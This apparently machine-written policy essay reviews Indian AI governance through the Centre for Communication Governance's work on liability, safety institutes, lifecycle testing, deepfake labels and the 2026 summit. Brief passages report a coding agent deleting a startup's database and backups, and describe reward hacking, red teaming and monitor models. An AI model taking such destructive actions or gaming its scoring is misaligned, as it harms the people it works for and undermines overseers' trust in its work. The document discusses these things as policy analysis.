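Under existing law, Kamala can complain to the department and file a right-to-information request for the records behind the decision. She may not think to ask about software, because the department has no general duty to tell her that it used any. To show that the same error had affected other pensioners, she would need records about them, which may now be harder to get. The campaign group Common Cause objected in its *Recommendations for Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules (DPDP) 2025* (2025) that the DPDP Act had amended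 the Right to Information Act's clause on personal information. An official might cite the amended clause to refuse her request.

Data protection law fits her case fairly well, since the department has linked her to the wrong record. Under the draft Rules, the state could process personal data to provide benefits only if the processing was lawful, accurate and secure, according to TaxGuru. But the main duties do not apply until May 2027, and even then she might wait 90 days for a response. A penalty from the Board would not restore her pension. If every record about her were correct, but a model had wrongly classified her as too well off because of where she lived, she would have nothing to correct. She would instead need a right to contest automated decisions, as CCG requested in 2020.

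She could also petition a High Court on constitutional grounds. A judge could order the department to resume payment, but litigation is slow and expensive for someone who has just lost her income. Consumer law is a poor fit, since she bought neither the software nor the pension.

CCG's proposals would help most before the pension stopped. An audit that tested unusual cases should include people with the same name, and an official would have to review the decision before it took effect. If both safeguards failed, monitoring might reveal a sudden rise in cancelled pensions. Kamala could file a guided complaint, and an ombudsperson could audit the system and find other victims, so she wouldn't have to prove a pattern. Other states that used the same software might then learn of the problem from an incident report.

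The proposals do not settle who would repay Kamala for the months of pension she missed. The department could rightly blame the company for matching people by name alone, and the company could rightly reply that the department had skipped the human check. It would be simplest for Kamala to claim the money from the department, which owed her the pension, and for the department to recover part of the cost from the company. CCG's submission does not propose this or any other way of dividing the cost.

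### Standards for every model

Four years after the submission, two CCG researchers asked for duties that would make such cases easier to investigate. In *From Brussels to New Delhi*, which the technology news site MediaNama published on 6 May 2024, Singh and Giridhar (2024) called for standards of transparency, explainability and accuracy for all AI models. They noted that insurers, employers and others in India were already using AI without any legal duty to disclose it or to prioritise accurate and fair results, and that the people affected had no recourse.

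Singh and Giridhar were writing about the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets heavier duties for high-risk ones. They admired the baseline of protection it created but thought its categories were too rigid. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT did not fit these categories because people use the models for so many tasks. They also thought the Act treated emotion recognition inconsistently, banning it in schools and workplaces but allowing it in migration and law enforcement.

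A baseline for every model avoids having to sort systems into categories, but its standards are harder to define for some systems than for others. Accuracy has a fairly clear meaning for software that matches pension records, but a much less clear one for a chatbot that writes poems. Singh and Giridhar did not define it or say how the standards would vary. CCG's 2020 submission had called for stricter checks as risk increased, which is consistent with a universal baseline only if the baseline is light and dangerous uses carry additional duties. A duty to disclose the use of AI would be a good candidate for the baseline, because it is easy to meet and without it people like Kamala may never know what to ask about.

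The government's next major proposal was the MeitY subcommittee's report of January 2025. CCG appears not to have published a response to it. Comments were due by 27 February, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Report on AI governance guidelines* (2025). Two other Indian digital rights groups, the Centre for Internet & Society and SFLC.in, did publish responses, SFLC.in's under the title *Recommendations on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*. A list of CCG publications from June 2025 to March 2026 contains no response, but it begins after the deadline, so CCG may have sent comments privately or published them elsewhere. CCG later discussed the Guidelines and incident databases with Krishnan of MeitY on its podcast.

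### The government's reply, and a test of consumer law

*India AI Governance Guidelines* agreed with part of CCG's diagnosis. It acknowledged that regulators do not fully understand how developers, deployers and users relate to one another, and asked for greater transparency about what each does. It proposed to apply its accountability principle through graded liability. Its short-term priorities included clear liability regimes, and it wanted companies to publish transparency reports and provide ways to complain. Under the guidelines, the government could add rights or obligations if existing law could not deal with new risks to individuals.

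Graded liability would place the heaviest liability on those who could have prevented the harm, without punishing a small developer for a customer's misuse. But it is a principle for a future regime, and the committee did not work out how to divide the liability. It could also leave a victim without compensation if every company had taken reasonable care and the system still failed. Until the government makes complaint channels compulsory, the companies least interested in fairness can choose not to provide them.

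In 2026 the committee's chair, Balaraman Ravindran, and three co-authors at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras tested the claim that existing law is enough. Their working paper, *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, examined the Consumer Protection Act of 2019. It found the Act's definitions of harm and deficient service wide enough to cover many AI failures, according to ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026). For instance, a customer could rely on these definitions if a chatbot gave false information about refunds.

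Proving the case would be harder, because a consumer must show that a defect caused the harm, and the authors expected the usual tests for defect and causation to be difficult to apply to AI. Kakkar and Singh had raised the same problem in 2020. They asked for a detailed study of consumer law and suggested changing the burden of proof so that consumers would not have to explain the inner workings of a system they could not inspect. The IIT Madras authors recommended that the government's new AI bodies and the consumer protection authority study the issue further, and that the AI Safety Institute give consumer forums technical help.

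The working paper also takes up a question CCG left open, which is how to divide responsibility along the supply chain. The Act has separate categories for manufacturers, sellers and service providers. Ravindran and his co-authors thought everyone in the AI chain could technically fit into one of them, but the Act assumes their roles are distinct. One of their examples was an incident reported in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the database and backups of a startup called PocketOS. Anthropic had built the underlying model, another company had turned it into an agent with its product Cursor, and PocketOS was using the agent, so each could blame a decision made by one of the others.

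Courts can divide fault between companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman harmed as a child by her compulsive use of Instagram and YouTube, and held Meta 70 per cent responsible and Google 30 per cent. But the two companies ran separate products, so the jury did not have to trace one failure through several suppliers. The paper also cautions that American law differs from India's.

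No AI-related consumer case had reached the Indian courts, which the authors attributed to low public awareness and enforcement agencies' limited technical capacity. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence of whether the Act works. They concluded overall that the Act "seems adequate" for AI systems that deal with consumers. This gives the government's position some support in shopping, banking and other private services, but it offers little to a pensioner like Kamala or to someone the police have misidentified.

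## AI safety, safety institutes and labels on synthetic content

Consumer courts and ombudspersons deal with AI systems after they fail. Since late 2025, CCG has written more about preventing failures, first in a report on the public institutes that test AI and then in one on the stages of building and running an AI system. Both reports, supported by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, focus on the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. These countries often use AI systems that companies built and tested elsewhere.

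### A safety institute for India

An AI safety institute (AISI) tests AI systems and develops safety methods and standards, usually as part of a government. Britain set up the first after hosting an AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and a year later India was preparing its own. Sridhar (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* that the Indian institute would develop standards, identify risks, share information with other countries and produce toolkits that companies could use to evaluate their systems. Enforcement stays with the sector regulators, so the institute's findings can keep a dangerous product off the market only if a regulator acts on them.

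The Centre for Communication Governance's (CCG) *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* compares existing and planned AI safety institutes in eleven jurisdictions. Four are in Asia (China, India, Japan and Singapore), three in Europe (Britain, France and the European Union), three in the Americas (Brazil, Canada and the United States) and one in Africa (Kenya). According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *AI Safety Institutes in the Global South*, CCG chose them to represent each region of the world and include its major jurisdictions. The features it compared include governance structure, objectives and functions. Some of the institutes were still being planned, so part of the comparison covers intentions rather than results. In its summary of the report, CCG does not assess India's institute separately.

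CCG doubts that new institutes can simply copy the older ones. They may have less money and fewer specialists, and their countries have little representation in international safety work, which weakens their position when they look for partners. Some governments have shifted their focus from safety to innovation, and CCG worries about how this would affect countries where bias and low digital literacy remain serious problems. It advises new institutes to give different groups a meaningful role in their governance, seek more representation abroad and choose carefully where they spend technical and financial resources.

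The advice on resources is the hardest to follow. *Insights Document*, Mago and Tewari's summary of discussions that CCG helped to organise before India's AI summit, suggests that safety institutes could also identify harms to workers, support training and strengthen the workforce. This work is worthwhile, but an institute with few engineers will test fewer systems if it takes on all of it. India's institute would probably do better to start with work that foreign institutes are unlikely to do for it, such as tests in Indian languages, and to share with partners the cost of evaluating the most advanced models.

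CCG launched the report in New Delhi on 6 November 2025, the day after the ministry released the AI Governance Guidelines. About 100 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part, according to CCG's event notice, *Operationalising AI Safety*. The launch was an official "pre-summit event" under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. CCG also drew on the day's discussions for its second report.

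### Safety over the life of a system

The second report, *Operationalising AI Safety* (Dash, Choudaha and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026, during the week of the summit. It is based on a review of academic and technical literature, policy reports and legal analysis, and on interviews with experts. It names five of them, including the founder of the Indian group Tattle Civic Technologies, a director of Data Privacy Brasil and a researcher at Microsoft. It does not attribute remarks to individuals, so readers cannot tell whether a point came from a company or one of its critics.

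Dash and colleagues think an AI system's safety depends partly on where people use it, which institutions supervise it and what social conditions its data reflects. They therefore find technical writing on safety too narrow, since it tends to concentrate on accuracy, robustness, reliability and security. They call their broader view a socio-technical approach, a term CCG had already used in 2020. One of their examples is an algorithm that predicted patients' future medical needs from their past healthcare costs. It gave priority to white patients because equally ill Black patients had faced barriers to care, so less had been spent on them. More accurate cost data would not have fixed this, because the designers had treated spending as a measure of need.

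The approach also covers the working conditions of people who label training data, job losses and the energy used by data centres. This breadth is a problem for a safety institute, which can check whether a model misreads Tamil but has no obvious way to pass or fail a model on its effect on the labour market. That effect is better left to other parts of government.

Dash and colleagues divide the life of a system into five stages and identify risks, safeguards and difficulties for the Global South at each. The table lists some of the main ones.

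| Stage | Risks | Safeguards | Difficulties in the Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception and planning | A vague purpose; no contact with the people affected | A written list of intended and excluded uses; consultation; clear allocation of responsibility | Global companies may have little incentive to learn about smaller markets |
| Data collection and preparation | Missing groups; data taken without informed consent | Records of where data came from; rebalanced datasets | Consent notices in unfamiliar languages; inconsistent paper records |
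| Model design and training | Biased algorithms; inputs designed to fool the model | Training on hostile inputs; a second model that monitors the first | Little digital data in many languages |
| Verification and validation | Tests that miss real conditions | Sandboxes, benchmarks, simulated attacks, audits, trials | Benchmarks centred on English |
| Deployment and after | Declining accuracy as conditions change | Monitoring, incident reports, retraining | Few resources for monitoring |

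Some of the local cases are more useful than the general advice. In Zanzibar, many patients of government health services did not know who could see their data or why it was being collected, partly because the policies were difficult to translate into Swahili. A better example is Uli, a South Asian dataset for detecting online abuse in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. Its makers chose annotators who were women or members of the LGBTQIA+ community, so the people most likely to receive the abuse helped to define it.

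### Testing before release

A safety institute would have most to do in the fourth stage, verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets the requirements its developers set, and validation means checking that it does its job in the setting where people will use it. A farming chatbot might pass verification because its answers match its source documents, then fail validation because farmers describe a crop disease in words the developers never tested.

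Conventional software has defined inputs and specified behaviour, so a tester knows what result to expect. With AI, the tester may have no reliable way to decide what the correct output is, which is known as the "oracle problem". This problem is worst for systems that adapt to their surroundings over a long period. The number of possible situations also makes AI hard to test. Dash and colleagues cite research that found adequate testing of self-driving cars for fatal accidents would require 433 million kilometres of driving.

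The Centre also warns against testing a model in isolation. Software that predicts students' grades from typical past performance may reinforce inequality between rich and poor students, even if its designers tried to avoid that. A tester would find the unfairness only by looking at which students gain or lose from the predictions.

The safeguards begin with laboratory tests and end with trials in real conditions. In a technical sandbox, developers limit the system's running time and memory access so that a failure does no damage outside. In a regulatory sandbox, officials supervise tests under relaxed rules. Dash and colleagues view regulatory sandboxes more favourably than Kakkar and Singh did, but they warn that developers could use them to escape responsibility, and they point to the European Union's requirement for a written plan. In red teaming, testers simulate attacks by trying to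 make a system produce violent content or leak private data. Dash and colleagues suggest including local civil society groups, who may know how an authoritarian official or a local criminal would misuse the system. The final trials require informed consent and qualified supervisors.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks and scores for comparing models, need particular care because companies have a conflict of interest. They raise money on the strength of their results and can influence how the tests are designed. An internal auditor can see the logs and design documents but has a similar conflict, because they work for the company that wants to release the product. The risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Dash and colleagues cite, separates the people who build or use a system from those who test it. For a high-risk system, this separation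 is more useful than another benchmark.

In the Global South, even a test run honestly can measure the wrong thing, because translations of English benchmarks are often full of errors and miss local customs and informal rules. Dash and colleagues want local communities to help write new benchmarks. They also name caste, class and regional dialect as categories to examine in audits at the deployment stage. This partly fills a gap in CCG's 2020 submission, which borrowed a European equality checklist without adapting it to caste. They do not supply a test for caste bias, so the institute or a university would still have to write one.

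The report's stated limits affect how far India can use it. Dash and colleagues rely heavily on rules and examples from the EU, the UK and the US, because regulation elsewhere is new and public information about it is scarce. This sits awkwardly with their warning against importing safety frameworks without regard to local conditions. They describe the duties in the EU's AI Act in detail, but not which ones an Indian regulator with a small technical staff should adopt first. They also acknowledge that the stages overlap and may not suit every kind of model equally well. They do not analyse risks and safeguards by the type of organisation responsible, so the division of liability between a developer and its customer remains as unclear as it was in 2020.

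### Alignment and catastrophic risk

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Dash and colleagues describe "reward hacking", in which a system exploits a flaw in the way its developers score it and earns a high score without doing the task properly. They add that people disagree about values, so developers have no universally accepted set to build in. Their example of misalignment is a social media system that learns to maximise engagement and may end up promoting political misinformation.

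They are much more sceptical about catastrophic risk. They report that some AI researchers consider advanced AI a major threat to human existence, and that recent literature describes how AI could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and political manipulation. But they call predictions of an inevitable apocalypse "inflated". They associate the subject with effective altruism, a movement that has funded technical safety research, and with its billionaire donors. They believe the focus on catastrophic risk draws attention away from present harms and companies' growing power.

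The criticism of the donors is weaker than the point about attention, because a donor's motives may explain why a subject receives money but do not show whether the danger is real. Dash and colleagues say that safety research should give equal weight to the full range of risks, yet across the five stages they propose no specific test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Such tests would be an obvious task for a national safety institute. The omission looks more serious now that MeitY has blamed developments in advanced models for the delay to its consultation paper on an AI law.

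Mago and Tewari take a more balanced position, wanting work on long-term risks to be accompanied by attention to harms that are already happening, especially in the Global South. The same disagreement came up at a meeting that CCG co-hosted during the summit. Tewari and Hickok (2026), in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, report that many participants put biased outputs, discrimination and misinformation first, and that one complained of a "tyranny of small differences" among people who agreed on the broad goals. The participants proposed to start working together on present harms without waiting for an agreed definition of safety. That is sensible for civil society organisations, but a government also has to prepare for rare disasters, because no one else will do it for the public.

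### Labels on synthetic content

India's first binding rules aimed at AI were a response to deepfakes. In October 2025 MeitY published draft amendments extending the IT Rules, which govern intermediaries such as social media platforms, to "synthetically generated information", meaning content made or altered by computer so that it appears real. According to Outlook Money, the ministry's reason was that viral deepfakes had shown how generative AI could create "convincing falsehoods", which people could use to ruin reputations, influence elections or commit fraud. The amendments would give labelling and traceability a clear legal basis.

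There is a good case for this, because someone who receives a cloned recording of a relative's voice asking for money cannot inspect how it was made, but the company whose software produced it can mark the file from the start. The draft relied on platforms and creators to label content. According to Deccan Herald, users would declare synthetic content, platforms would check it by technical means, and a label would cover at least 10 per cent of an image or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip.

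Groups that favour transparency criticised the draft. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, was concerned that the ministry had begun regulating AI by amending rules written for intermediaries. CCG responded with *Limits of Labelling*, an article that MediaNama published on 19 November 2025. Its title shows that CCG did not think labels would be enough, and *Operationalising AI Safety* gives two reasons for doubt.

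Dash and colleagues note that watermarks and traceability can threaten privacy, because users' personal data may be misused if the law lacks adequate safeguards. A mark that identifies only the software is fairly harmless, but one that can be traced to an account could identify a satirist to the politician she has mocked.

The other reason concerns how people respond to warnings. Dash and colleagues cite studies that found users in India, Brazil and China place particularly high trust in AI systems and algorithmic decisions. They therefore doubt that telling people they are dealing with a chatbot, as European law requires, will be enough. The same doubt applies to labels on images and recordings, although trusting a chatbot's advice is not quite the same as believing a video. Dash and colleagues still expect disclosure to help against deception and impersonation. It works best for viewers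 who want to know whether a clip is real. It does little for a woman in a fake sexual image, who is humiliated even if every viewer knows the image is synthetic. Fraudsters also have no reason to disclose that their content is synthetic.

The ministry notified the final amendments on 10 February 2026. They kept the requirements for labels and provenance information, which shows where content came from, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. CCG's privacy concern therefore still applies. The amendments also gave platforms three hours to remove unlawful content after it is flagged, and shortened the time for handling complaints. The government thought too much damage occurred within the old time limits.

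The three-hour removal deadline in the final rules helps victims of sexual deepfakes in a way that a label cannot, because they need the content taken down quickly. But three hours is very little time to decide whether a political parody is unlawful. Platforms have good reason to remove first, since missing the deadline risks legal trouble and removing a lawful post risks only an annoyed user. The rules would be fairer if the person who posted the content could get a similarly quick decision on restoring it.

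An AI-generated video from September 2026 shows another gap. It depicted V. D. Satheesan, the chief minister of Keralam (Kerala), dancing to a song, and attracted millions of views. Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* points out that India can require labels, order removals and protect personality rights through the courts, but has no single law on copying someone's face, voice and movements without permission. A label would tell viewers that Satheesan never danced, but would not settle whether the video's maker needed his consent or whether satire should be an exception.

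### The AI Impact Summit and the United Nations

CCG has pursued the same concerns abroad, mainly by trying to involve more people in AI governance. In 2025 it launched Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) with the Global Network Initiative, a forum on technology and human rights that brings together companies, academics and civil society. Sarkar (2026), in *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance*, explains that earlier AI summits involved few civil society groups and academics. Critics had made this complaint about the 2025 Paris summit in particular, where groups from outside the rich countries were even scarcer.

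The coalition held meetings on four continents before the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026. It ran two days of its own events in New Delhi during the summit week, and the main event had about 500 participants and 120 speakers. The programme included privacy harms in AI models and the use of AI in digital public infrastructure, subjects that Sarkar thought the official summit might not cover.

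The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) had high hopes for the summit. Announcing its *Insights Document* before the summit opened, CCG called India's turn as host a "critical opportunity" to advance the priorities of the Global South. It warned that rules based on rich countries' priorities or "abstract risk models" would overlook how people in poorer and more unequal countries experience AI. On 18 February, Hindustan Times carried a CCG article about India's "unique opportunity" to establish a new global model of AI governance. By 7 March, the headline on another CCG article, in Deccan Herald, was "AI summit: Broad consensus, soft impact". Newspapers often write their own headlines, but the change of tone fits the outcome.

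Future of Privacy Forum's *Taking stock* counts 600,000 attendees at the summit and 92 signatories to the New Delhi Declaration, but the declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, as the American think tank Brookings notes. Brookings also gives a different explanation for the move away from safety that CCG regrets, which is that much of the world wants access to AI and fears exclusion through economic barriers, regulation or products that do not suit its needs. If so, some governments in the Global South helped to bring about the change, and CCG cannot treat it only as something that richer countries imposed on them.

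The coalition's own meetings also exposed disagreements. *Mapping Faultlines* (Jabeen, Choudaha and colleagues, 2026) records that some panellists questioned the term "Global South", which outsiders had applied to very different countries. Others said that copying foreign laws could fail where the state had less capacity. Industry representatives put the regulatory burden on digital sectors in some jurisdictions at roughly 30 to 40 per cent. The figure is hard to use without knowing what it is a percentage of, but the worry is reasonable, because a large company can absorb compliance costs that would stop a start-up in Nairobi from selling abroad. This gives poorer countries a practical reason to want compatible standards, even if they reject a single global law.

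After the summit, MAP-AI sent recommendations to the United Nations for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These included rules grounded in international human rights, funding for countries with few resources, and stronger oversight of governments and industry, according to the Centre for Communication Governance's *Written Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The coalition also asked the UN to hold regional consultations and set up lasting working groups, drawing on the experience of internet governance.

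Working groups can still leave the important decisions to others. Mago and Tewari observed that civil society and academic organisations from the Global South often remain in consultative roles, with little influence over agendas or results. A better test of influence than the number of people invited would be whether participants have a right to put items on the agenda, or whether governments have a duty to explain why they rejected a proposal. Enforcement is harder at the UN than at home, because recommendations from a UN dialogue take effect only if governments choose to adopt them.
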